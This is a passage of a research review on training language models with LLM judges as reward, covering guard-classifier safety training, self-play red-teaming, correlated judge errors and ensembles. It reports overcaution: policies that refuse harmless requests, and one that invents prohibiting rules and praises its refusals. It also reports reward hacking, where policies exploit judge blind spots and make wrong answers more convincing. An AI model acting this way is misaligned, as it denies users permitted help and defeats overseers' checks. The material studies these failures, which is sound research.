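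Testing GPT-4o-mini before training would have given little warning of this. On the starting model's medical replies, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria and wrongly credited only 10.3%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a false accept rate is a property of the particular text, not of the judge, and must be measured on the judged model's own mistakes. Those mistakes keep changing while a policy trains, so a developer would have to keep repeating the measurement.

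## What happened when safety behaviour was trained on a judge's verdicts

Most of the training experiments described so far used maths or code. In safety training, a policy can satisfy the judge more easily, by refusing requests without learning which ones are dangerous.

### Rewarding only "safe" verdicts

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how the Qwen team used its own guard as the judge to train Qwen3-4B, a small model that can either answer directly or write out its thinking first. All the training prompts came from the harmful sections of WildJailbreak, a public collection of plain and disguised requests. Qwen3-4B answered each prompt eight times, and the team dropped any prompt whose replies were all safe or all unsafe, because the model learns nothing from identical rewards.

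The team tried two rewards. The guard-only reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both the thinking and the final reply "safe", and 0 if it labelled either one "unsafe" or "controversial". The mixed reward added a second reward model, WorldPM, which gave each reply a helpfulness score w:

- unsafe thinking or reply: −10 or w, whichever is lower
- refusal: −5 or w, whichever is lower
- any other reply: w

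The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. The team used two models other than Qwen3Guard to judge safety, in case the policy had learned to exploit Qwen3Guard's mistakes. These were WildGuard, another guard classifier, and Qwen3-235B, a much larger general-purpose model. The team also used WildGuard to count refusals.

| Mode | Training reward | Safe, according to WildGuard | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
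|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | None (starting model) | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Without thinking | Guard-only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Without thinking | Mixed | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |
| With thinking | None (starting model) | 59.0% | 43.8% | 6.5% |
| With thinking | Guard-only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.2% |
| With thinking | Mixed | 97.4% | 83.4% | 6.2% |

With the guard-only reward, the policy refused 96.6% of prompts. The team doesn't specify which prompts this rate covers. If it covers all 2,210, the policy refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts, even if it refused every harmful one.

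This happened mainly because the objective gave a refusal the same reward as a careful answer that explained the danger or offered an alternative. A more accurate judge would not have prevented it. Every training prompt was harmful, so a refusal was always safe, and Qwen3Guard correctly passed it. Adding harmless prompts would not have been enough, because refusing a harmless prompt is safe too.

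Wrong verdicts can still make the reward favour refusals. With a perfect judge, refusals and careful answers both earn 1, so the reward favours neither. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of careful answers, careful answers earn 0.95 on average, while refusals still earn 1. Scoring "controversial" as 0 may have had a similar effect, since a careful answer about a dangerous topic is more likely to get that label than a refusal is.

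Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, saw the same collapse with a different judge. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on harmful prompts, using a moderation classifier's scores as the reward. The reward soon levelled off, the replies became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests. They then mixed in harmless prompts and scored the replies to them for helpfulness, which reduced the refusals. As they raised the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%, the model became safer but refused more.

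### What the mixed reward left behind

Training with the mixed reward reduced refusals below the starting model's level. But in thinking mode, Qwen3-4B's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 55.9 to 51.2. The safety results also depended on which of the two evaluators was used. When Qwen3-4B replied without thinking, WildGuard classified 1.9% of its replies as unsafe, while Qwen3-235B classified 13.5% as unsafe.

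WildGuard and Qwen3-235B had disagreed about the starting model too, but over a smaller share of the replies that Qwen3-235B labelled unsafe. WildGuard must have passed at least 32% of those replies before training and at least 85% afterwards. One explanation is that training removed only the harm that guard classifiers recognise. Another is that Qwen3-235B applies stricter rules, and the trained policy now writes many replies that break those rules but not WildGuard's. Human labels could be used to test these explanations, but the team didn't collect any for this test.

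The first explanation is plausible because the mixed reward, like the one OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores a useful harmful reply higher than a refusal if the judge passes both. Under the guard-only reward, both score 1. Switching to the mixed reward stops blanket refusal, but it also creates an incentive to produce useful harmful replies that the judge passes.

Some developers reward answering only where the rulebook calls for it. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave up to 1.5 points for a safe reply to a harmful prompt. For a harmless prompt on a sensitive subject, they gave 0.5 for safety and 1 for answering. Training their 4-billion-parameter model to imitate examples first raised its average refusal rate on harmless prompts from 6.0% to 16.3%. Reinforcement learning then brought the rate back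 to 6.0%.

That average combines a fall in refusals on one benchmark with rises on the other four. Compared with the starting model, refusals fell from 19.8% to 6.0% on OR-Bench, which comes from the same project as the harmless training prompts. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, they rose from 3.2% to 7.6%. Qwen3Guard supplied the training rewards and also scored the evaluation, so the reported safety score of 98.9% counts any harmful reply that Qwen3Guard missed as safe.

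### Training on a judge with a known blind spot

Lee and colleagues came closer to a direct test because, before training on Jev's verdicts, they had measured its errors and found that all the confident errors were false accepts. For each reply to a harmful prompt, Jev estimated the probability p that the reply was harmful, and the policy received a reward of 1 − p. On other prompts, replies that were more likely to be refusals received lower rewards, which removed the incentive to refuse everything.

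The researchers defined Jev's blind spot as the harmful replies that it labelled safe with at least 93% confidence. Qwen3Guard labelled every reply for reference, and its labels did not affect the rewards. The researchers compared the first 50 training steps with the second half of the run.

The number of harmful replies in the blind spot fell in all 11 runs, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. But in most runs the number that Jev caught fell faster, so the blind spot's share of the remaining harmful replies grew. Suppose a policy starts with 200 harmful replies in every 1,000, of which 20 are in the blind spot, and ends with 40, of which 10 are in the blind spot. The number in the blind spot has halved, but its share of all harmful replies has risen from 10% to 25%.

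The result changed when the researchers rounded Jev's verdicts, giving a reward of 1 if p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Harm in the blind spot rose in both runs, which used Llama-3.1-8B.

GRPO's formula suggests why. Early in training, a group might contain five refusals (p = 0.01), one harmful reply from the blind spot (p = 0.06) and two harmful replies that Jev catches (p = 0.95). The reply from the blind spot scores well above the group's average, so training encourages it under either reward. Later, the policy stops writing replies that Jev catches, and the group contains seven refusals and one reply from the blind spot.

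| Group | Advantage of the missed reply, reward 1 − p | Advantage of the missed reply, rounded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Five refusals, one missed reply, two caught | +0.47 | +0.58 |
| Seven refusals, one missed reply | −2.65 | 0 |

GRPO magnifies the small difference between the unrounded rewards of 0.99 and 0.94, so training now discourages the harmful reply. If the rewards are rounded, all eight replies earn 1 and training has no effect. This explanation assumes that Jev still rates the harmful reply as slightly riskier than a refusal. If it doesn't, the unrounded reward can't correct the mistake either.

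The reference judge, Qwen3Guard, makes these results less certain. When people checked replies from the last 50 steps that Jev had passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, they labelled only 13.3% as harmful. Much of the "missed harm" may therefore have been false alarms by Qwen3Guard, and a check of the final steps alone can't show whether the real misses rose or fell. The results also depended on the choice of reference. When WildGuard supplied the reward, missed harm rose significantly in one of two runs according to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model used as the second reference.

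Overall safety still improved a great deal. When training also rewarded helpfulness, the success rate of harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B on the HarmBench test fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3%.

### Needless refusals that the judge approved

A judge can also cause over-refusal by approving refusals it should fail. Liu and colleagues found an extreme case while training models to follow ordinary instructions. Their judges scored the general quality of replies, with harmlessness as one of several criteria.

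The researchers treated gpt-oss-120b as the correct judge and used its scores, from 0 to 9, to train smaller judges. Some gave a score directly, and others reasoned first. They then trained policies on each judge's scores for up to 1,200 steps and had gpt-oss-120b rate the results. The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before policy training, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

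| Judge | Agreement | Policies' final ratings from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score, with written criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 14B, direct score | 87.8 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned without examples | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 4B, reasoning learned without examples | 85.1 | Low |

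A judge's agreement did not predict how the policies trained on it would be rated. Policies trained on the judge with the highest agreement received low ratings, while those trained on a much smaller judge with lower agreement received high ratings. Policies trained on the direct-scoring judges got nearly the maximum score from those judges even as their ratings from gpt-oss-120b fell.

The high ratings were undeserved. The researchers read 100 replies from a Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it used the same strategy throughout: it refused the request, invented a rule that prohibited it, and added a passage praising the refusal. It refused even a request for an essay on good habits. As a judge, gpt-oss-120b approved this strategy even when its instructions were rewritten to warn against it. GPT-4.1, which judges a public benchmark, preferred the policy's replies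 to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

In this case, the judge's errors were false accepts, and the policy could trigger them at any time. Adding harmless prompts worked for Kim and colleagues but would not have helped here, because the training set already consisted of ordinary requests.

The smaller judges probably inherited the weakness from gpt-oss-120b along with its reasoning, because judges that hadn't learned from its reasoning led to policies that gpt-oss-120b rated poorly. Comparing either reasoning judge with gpt-oss-120b, its teacher, could not reveal a fault they shared. A short training run might also have missed the problem, since ratings rose slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then climbed quickly.

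### When an attacker and a defender share a judge

Some developers train two roles against each other. An attacker writes prompts meant to draw out bad replies, a defender answers them, and one judge decides who wins. The judge's mistakes affect both which prompts the defender gets and how it learns to answer them.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, use one model for both roles. A judge scores each reply from s = 1, for a refusal or safe redirection, to s = 5, for full compliance with a harmful request:

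attacker's reward = (s − 1)/4

defender's reward = (5 − s)/4

The two rewards always add up to 1, so a mistake that helps one side hurts the other by the same amount. To see what follows, suppose the judge gives only scores of 1 and 5, and let h be the defender's chance of giving a harmful reply to some kind of prompt. The attacker earns 1 when the judge catches a harmful reply or wrongly flags a harmless one:

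attacker's average reward = (1 − α)h + β(1 − h) = β + Jh

Three invented kinds of prompt show where this leads the attacker:

| Kind of prompt | h | α | β | Attacker's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge is reliable | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Judge misses most harm | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Judge often flags harmless replies | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The defender is most dangerous on prompts where the judge wrongly accepts its harmful replies. Each false accept rewards the defender for a harmful reply, but these prompts earn the attacker the least, so it learns to write others. This limits the damage during training, because the defender has fewer chances to be rewarded for harmful replies of this kind. It also leaves the gap largely unexplored, and real attackers have no reason to avoid it.

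False rejects have the opposite effect. The attacker is rewarded most for the third kind, where the defender did nothing wrong. The defender can improve its score only by switching to replies the judge accepts, such as plain refusals.

The replay system in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* would strengthen this effect. It stores prompts on which the defender scored badly and repeats them until the score improves, giving priority to the lowest scores. If the judge wrongly rejects a reply, the prompt is stored and the defender trains on it until it finds a reply that passes. The prompt isn't stored when the judge wrongly accepts a reply, because that counts as a success. However, the system saves the underlying harmful goal for the attacker to try again, so the attacker may still expose the weakness another way.

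### Adding harmless prompts to the game

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, include harmless prompts and reward the defender for answering them. The defender gains a points for a harmless reply and loses a for a harmful one. It also gains b points for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses b for doing the reverse. The attacker gets the negative of the defender's total. A judge supplies all the labels, including whether the prompt itself is harmful, so a single wrong label reverses the lesson:

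| Judge's label for a harmless prompt | Defender's reward for a harmless answer | Defender's reward for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless (correct) | a + b | a − b |
| Harmful (wrong) | a − b | a + b |

The attacker gains 2b whenever it rewrites a correctly labelled harmless prompt into one that the judge calls harmful, as long as the defender still answers such prompts. But a separate rule gives the attacker c points if the judge labels the rewritten prompt the same as the original and takes away c points if it doesn't, so changing the label also lowers its score by 2c. If c is at least as large as b, the attacker gains nothing overall from the change. This rule doesn't cover the judge's mistakes about replies, so when the judge calls a harmless reply harmful, the attacker gains 2a and keeps its c points.

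The paper also proves that if the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the defender's reply to every prompt is safe. If some prompt still drew an unsafe reply, the attacker would use it every time, and the defender would do better by refusing everything. But "safe" here means safe according to the judge. The attacker gains nothing from a harmful reply that the judge passes, so the defender can still give such replies at equilibrium.

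Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, point out another problem with giving the attacker and defender exactly opposite rewards. The attacker can win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a good refusal. As with blanket refusal, the problem is the training objective, and the judge's verdict may be correct. Their attacker instead tries to make the defender answer harmful prompts and decline harmless ones.

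This design could also make the attacker's choices depend less on the judge's mistakes. On a harmful prompt, the defender's reward depends on which reply declines better, and the attacker's depends on which reply complies more. A judge that is wrong about which reply declines better might still be right about which complies more, and the attacker would then keep exploring prompts where the judge makes the first mistake. But the same model makes both judgments, so its mistakes may be related.

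### Did the defenders refuse too much?

The analysis predicts that defenders will become too cautious about harmless prompts that look dangerous, because those are the prompts an attacker can use to trigger false rejects. Liu, Jiang and colleagues report how often five models answered two kinds of harmless prompt before and after training. The first kind, from WildJailbreak, uses wording that makes a harmless request appear harmful, much as the attacker does, and the second comes from XSTest.

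| Starting model | WildJailbreak, before | WildJailbreak, after | XSTest, before | XSTest, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.2% | 96.6% | 87.2% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.2% | 97.9% | 94.8% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.2% | 96.9% | 95.6% | 96.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 94.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with safety training removed | 99.2% | 80.6% | 98.8% | 92.0% |

All five models answered fewer of the disguised prompts, while four answered more of the XSTest questions. The attacker seems to contribute to the drop in disguised prompts answered. Qwen2.5-14B still answered 98.8% of them after training with the same judge but a fixed set of prompts, compared with 96.9% after training with an attacker.

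These results fit the prediction but don't confirm it, because practice against disguised harmful prompts could make a model wary of anything similar even with a perfect judge. Other parts of the set-up can also matter far more than the attacker. With the same judge, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 52.8% of the disguised prompts when it didn't reason privately before each move.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* provides weaker evidence. Its training used only harmful goals and gave the maximum reward for refusing, much like the Qwen team's guard-only reward. Yet the trained models refused 24% to 25% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, a lower rate than models with the other defences tested. Wang and colleagues don't report the rate before training, so it's unclear whether self-play raised or lowered it. Still, the result suggests that a training objective can permit blanket refusal without producing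 it.

The other half of the prediction, that false accepts leave gaps unexplored, is harder to check. One way is to test a defender against attackers that had a different judge. Qwen2.5-14B did better against three automated attackers from other projects. One attacker's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, but another's, which spreads its requests over several turns, fell only from 76% to 66%. The training game had only one turn, which could explain the smaller gain even if the judge made no mistakes.

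### The shortage of planted errors

All these experiments used judges with their natural faults, so the effects of wrong verdicts are hard to separate from those of the objective, the prompts and the model. A cleaner test would train the same policy twice, once on the best available verdicts and once on verdicts with a known error planted in them, as Egashira and colleagues did with arithmetic. There is little direct evidence of this kind for safeguards. The LeanGuard experiment planted errors in a guard classifier's labels, but those errors were random.

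*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes a test in five small grid-based games, where an agent built on the language model Claude Sonnet received warnings about dangerous actions and reflected on them between attempts. The researchers added false warnings at rates of up to 50%. In two games this made no difference, because the danger was easy to tell apart from ordinary moves. In a third, where the agent had to avoid pushing boxes into positions it couldn't undo, a 10% rate lowered the score from 43 to 35, and higher rates did not lower it further. The false warnings were again random, and the agent had only a few attempts at each game, so the test gives little evidence about the effect of patterned mistakes over hundreds of training steps.

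## Can several judges, or a more independent one, stop the spread?

Developers often replace a single judge with a vote. A jury of models labelled CHILLGuard's training data, and the Qwen team combined votes from its own models to label Qwen3Guard's. Voting helps when the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each pass 30% of bad replies, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, a bad reply gets through when exactly two judges pass it or all three do:

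majority's α = 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216

If three judges each pass 30% of bad replies and err independently, their majority vote passes 21.6%, and a vote of nine such judges passes 9.9%. But if the three judges always err on the same replies, the majority passes 30%, the same as one judge.

A stricter rule passes a reply only if all three judges approve it. If the judges make mistakes independently, this rule lets through 2.7% of bad replies. But it also rejects 14.3% of good replies if each judge wrongly rejects 5% of them.

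Voting can make a patterned mistake worse. In the earlier example of ten kinds of harmful text, the judge misses 25% of the texts in nine kinds and 75% in the tenth. Suppose three judges share these rates but err independently on individual texts. The majority misses 15.6% of the texts in the nine kinds and 84.4% in the tenth. Its overall miss rate falls from 30% to 22.5%, but a guard classifier trained on the votes gets even fewer correct labels for the kind it was already going to get wrong.

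### How much judges' mistakes overlap

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap for nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 people counted as correct. The correlation between two judges' errors, φ, is 0 if they coincide only by chance and 1 if they always coincide. It averaged 0.391, and a formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

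effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Here k is the number of judges. At this correlation, no number of judges would provide more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, effective votes.

A panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On three other sets of tasks, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent.

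Ambiguous sentences could account for some of this overlap, but the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes when Kohli kept only the pairs on which at least 80% of people agreed. Using judges from different companies barely helped. The average correlation was 0.389 between judges from different families and about 0.44 within a family, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

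Other tests show the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model answered correctly.

Better judges may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models, comparing each only with models from other developers. Their measure corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces:

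similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two judges that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions (0.9² + 0.1²) if their mistakes were independent. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A judge closely related to the policy it trains may therefore mark more of the policy's mistakes as correct.

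None of these studies measured safety verdicts. The closest evidence is from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where safety judges tended to misjudge the same replies.

### Where ensembles have helped

The best results for ensembles, groups of judges whose scores a developer combines, come from reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small reward models on the same preferences with different random seeds. The preferences came from a larger reward model that stood in for human judgment, and the researchers flipped 25% of them at random. They then combined the five scores by taking either the lowest or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

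With a single reward model, the true score eventually fell as the measured score rose, as Gao and colleagues had found. Both cautious rules prevented this when the researchers chose the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the final true score was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent the decline. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered its performance. Plain averaging didn't prevent the decline when a quarter of the preferences were wrong.

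The planted errors were random, which suited an ensemble. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used real human preferences and got more mixed results. It compared ensembles of reward models that were pre-trained separately with ensembles whose members shared a pre-training run and differed only in the final stage of training. Each ensemble, and a single reward model, picked the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared that pick with an ordinary summary. The larger model was trained on the same preferences, so it may share the smaller models' mistakes and overstate the win rates below. But a language model not trained on those preferences also favoured the ensembles' picks over the single reward model's.

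| Reward | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five reward models, shared pre-training | 87.3% |
| Five reward models, separate pre-training | 90% |

Pre-training the ensemble's members separately made them more different and the ensemble more useful. But policies still exploited preferences that every member shared. About half of a chatbot's replies were lists, compared with 8% in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length.

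Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why. Write each judge's error as c + u, where c is the same for every judge and u is independent. With k judges:

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

average disagreement = ((k − 1)/k) × Var(u)

If Var(c) is 1 and Var(u) is 4, one judge's error has a variance of 5. Averaging five judges reduces it to 1.8, and averaging 100 reduces it to 1.04, but adding more judges can't bring it below 1. As in Li and Cai's example of two teachers, the shared error cancels out when one judge's score is subtracted from another's, so sending experts only the disputed replies won't reveal it.

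In Afrin and Shihab's test, five judges whose scores were averaged picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge did, and their scores exaggerated quality less. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not do reliably better than the plain average. The answers came from a model that was right only 3% of the time, so the gain may not be the same size for stronger models.

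*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest argument for more elaborate methods. Its method tries to use patterns in many judges' scores to separate the quality of a reply from other influences, such as a shared preference for long answers. It reduced errors by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. The method normally assumes that quality is the strongest shared influence on the judges' scores. If a panel of safety judges shared a preference for apologetic wording that affected their scores more than safety did, the method could mistake that preference for safety. A small set of human ratings can replace this assumption.

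Other results are less encouraging. CARE was among the methods that did no better than the average in Afrin and Shihab's test. The reliable weighting methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody had tested either approach inside reinforcement learning, where a policy can search for whatever the judges still have in common.

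### Mistakes that pass every judge

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested what happens when a policy searches for such mistakes. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each problem in a set of school maths problems and judged them itself, without an answer key. Training then made the answers it had accepted more likely and those it had rejected less likely. After two rounds, the judge passed 94% of the policy's answers, up from 72%, but only about 20% were correct, as before. The three training runs gave similar results.

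Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by requiring short answers with little room for reasoning, which left many wrong answers for the judge to misjudge. In a control run that rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose by just three points and the judge's pass rate did not inflate. So the policy had little chance to earn reward by getting better at maths, and training on the judge's verdicts taught it to make its mistakes more convincing.

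The same wrong answers also fooled judges that had played no part in training:

| Judge | α before training | α after training | J before | J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must agree | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

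Requiring judges from all three families to agree hardly improved on using Llama alone. In its best run, the panel passed 55% of wrong answers, compared with 57% for Llama. Over three runs, the panel passed 65% on average.

Using the panel as the training reward didn't help. The policy learned to produce wrong answers that all three judges passed, and the share of its wrong answers passed unanimously rose from 41% to 73%. The share passed by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. When the policy was trained with a single judge, Qwen3-14B passed 77%, although the two figures come from test sets of different sizes.

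Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, saw a later collapse in a more favourable set-up. Their policy could reason before answering, and training on its own verdicts first raised its accuracy on school maths problems from about 30% to over 90%. With more training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The policy had begun to repeat its final answer and add empty assurances that it was correct. Averaging the verdicts of four models from different families made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

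### How large the gap can get

Zhou derives a limit on how far a judge can overrate a policy. Let a be the share of answers that are correct. The judge passes a share 1 − β of these and a share α of the rest, so:

pass rate − a = (1 − a)α − aβ ≤ 1 − a

The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When Qwen3-4B had little room to reason, it started at 21% accuracy, so the gap could reach at most 0.79, and training brought it to 0.74. When it could reason at length, its accuracy was 84%, and the gap was 0.09 out of a possible 0.16. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, accuracy was 89% and the judge slightly underrated the policy.

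This limit is reassuring for a chatbot that already handles most prompts well. If 98% of its replies are acceptable, its judge can overrate it by at most two percentage points. But the limit applies separately to each kind of prompt. On kinds that the chatbot usually handles badly, the judge could come to accept nearly all of the bad replies without changing the overall average much.

Training doesn't always lead the policy to these mistakes. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, changing only the random seed. In three runs, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy stayed flat. In the other two, the pass rate fell slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance, and the judge was no more likely to pass wrong answers than before. A developer who tried only one of those two seeds would have concluded that the judge was safe to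 train on.

### Why voting can't escape a shared weakness

Zhou's explanation is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. In an invented example where three judges vote, half of a policy's wrong answers are clumsy, and each judge passes 10% of them. The other half are convincing, and each judge passes 90% of them. Within each half, the judges err independently. Training then makes every wrong answer convincing.

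| Rule | Wrong answers passed before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 50% | 90% |
| Majority of three | 50% | 97.2% |
| All three must pass | 36.5% | 72.9% |

Three independent judges that each passed 50% of wrong answers would unanimously pass only 12.5%. The real figure before training is 36.5%, because the judges' mistakes overlap. After training, the majority vote does worse than one judge.

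Zhou proves a general version. If each judge is more likely to pass an answer the more plausible it looks, then so is a panel using any voting rule in which an extra vote to pass never causes a rejection. If some wrong answers are so plausible that every judge almost always passes them, any such panel will almost always pass them too. The proof depends on all the judges using the same signal, which is how plausible the answer looks. The panel could still reject a convincing mistake if one judge checked something else, such as whether a program runs, and could reject an answer on its own.

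### Making the judge answer first

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and passed the policy's answer only if the two matched. This gave Qwen3-4B a false accept rate of 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. When it was just told to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer if unsure, it passed 71.9% of wrong answers. The same method cut Llama-3.1-8B's false accept rate to 3.5% and raised its J from 0.08 to 0.91.

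The reason is simple if the judge's answer really is independent. It can pass a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Writing s for the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong:

α ≤ 1 − s

Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of these problems on its own, so an independent check should pass at most 7% of wrong answers. Under the first instruction, the judge passed 71.9% of them, so the policy's answer must have influenced the judge's supposedly separate solution.

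Zhou also hid the policy's answer completely until the judge had solved the problem. The judge then passed about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. When used as the training reward, this judge passed none of roughly 380 wrong answers over three runs. It didn't make the policy better at maths, but it stopped the judge's pass rate from inflating. With the Gemma policy, the pass rate didn't inflate in any of the three seeds tested, although one seed had shown no inflation with the ordinary judge either.

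### How far the remedy reaches

Conditions in the maths experiments favoured this remedy. The judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the policy, often the same model, got only about 20% right because it had so little room to reason. In the Gemma experiments, the judge that solved problems alone could also reason and write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge was limited to 256, so some of the improvement there may have come from longer reasoning.

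Results on programming were weaker. Zhou had judges choose among 16 programs for each problem and measured how far the share of programs they passed exceeded the share that worked. Making the judge write its own solution first reduced this gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B, and a 14-billion-parameter judge did no better. For Qwen3-1.7B, which usually couldn't solve the problems, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64.

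A safety verdict is harder still, because there is rarely one correct reply to match. Two safe replies to a question about overdoses can have almost no sentences in common. A judge could instead write down what an acceptable answer must include and leave out before reading the reply. Zhou suggests committing to such written criteria as future work. But the judge would still have to decide whether the reply met the criteria, and the reply's wording could influence that decision, just as a convincing solution influenced the maths judges.

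The method also can't correct errors the judge has already learned. Alloula and colleagues found that safety judges often kept applying rules they had already learned when the rulebook contradicted them, and such a judge would probably write those rules into its criteria. As with majority voting, there is only one wrong verdict, so a judge that gets it wrong will agree with any policy that also gets it wrong. When a judge labels prompts for a guard classifier, it sees no proposed answer that could influence it, so answering first would change nothing.

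## How much trusted checking is enough?

Having a judge answer first can't correct a rule it has learned wrongly, and voting keeps any mistake that all the voters share. A developer needs trusted checks to remove these mistakes. Trusted checks are verdicts from a more reliable source, such as an expert or a test that runs a program, whose errors are independent of the judge's.

The theories described so far call for different amounts of trusted checking. If mistakes are random, a developer needs only enough checks to estimate α and β. If a student can learn to avoid its teachers' mistakes, a few correct labels may be enough to identify which teachers should get more weight. If mistakes compound, every round of training needs some outside labels. And if the policy can exploit a mistake, the penalty from trusted verdicts must exceed the reward it gains from the exploit.

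### Mixing trusted verdicts into the rewards

At regular intervals during training, Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty judges from their arithmetic experiments with an exact check of the answer. When the judge's fault had caused a plateau, using the exact check on one step in ten was enough to turn the plateau into a delay. With the judge that passed any reply containing "python", infrequent exact checks only slightly slowed the policy's collapse, but using them on every second step prevented it.

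In most cases, the policy kept the rewarded habit anyway and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose that a share f of the steps uses trusted verdicts, that the policy's ordinary replies are right with probability a, and that the judge passes everything containing the trigger. The average rewards are then:

- ordinary reply: a
- trigger without a real attempt: 1 − f
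- trigger with a real attempt: fa + (1 − f)

| Trusted steps | Policy's accuracy | Ordinary reply | Trigger alone | Trigger with a real attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 20% | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| One in ten | 80% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| One in two | 20% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| One in two | 80% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

When one step in ten is trusted, the trigger alone earns more reward than honest arithmetic, even if the policy is right 80% of the time. When half the steps are trusted, the trigger alone earns more only if the policy is right less than half the time. But the trigger with a real attempt earns the most unless the policy is perfect or every step is trusted. The calculation ignores GRPO's rescaling of rewards, so it explains the direction of the results better than the exact thresholds.

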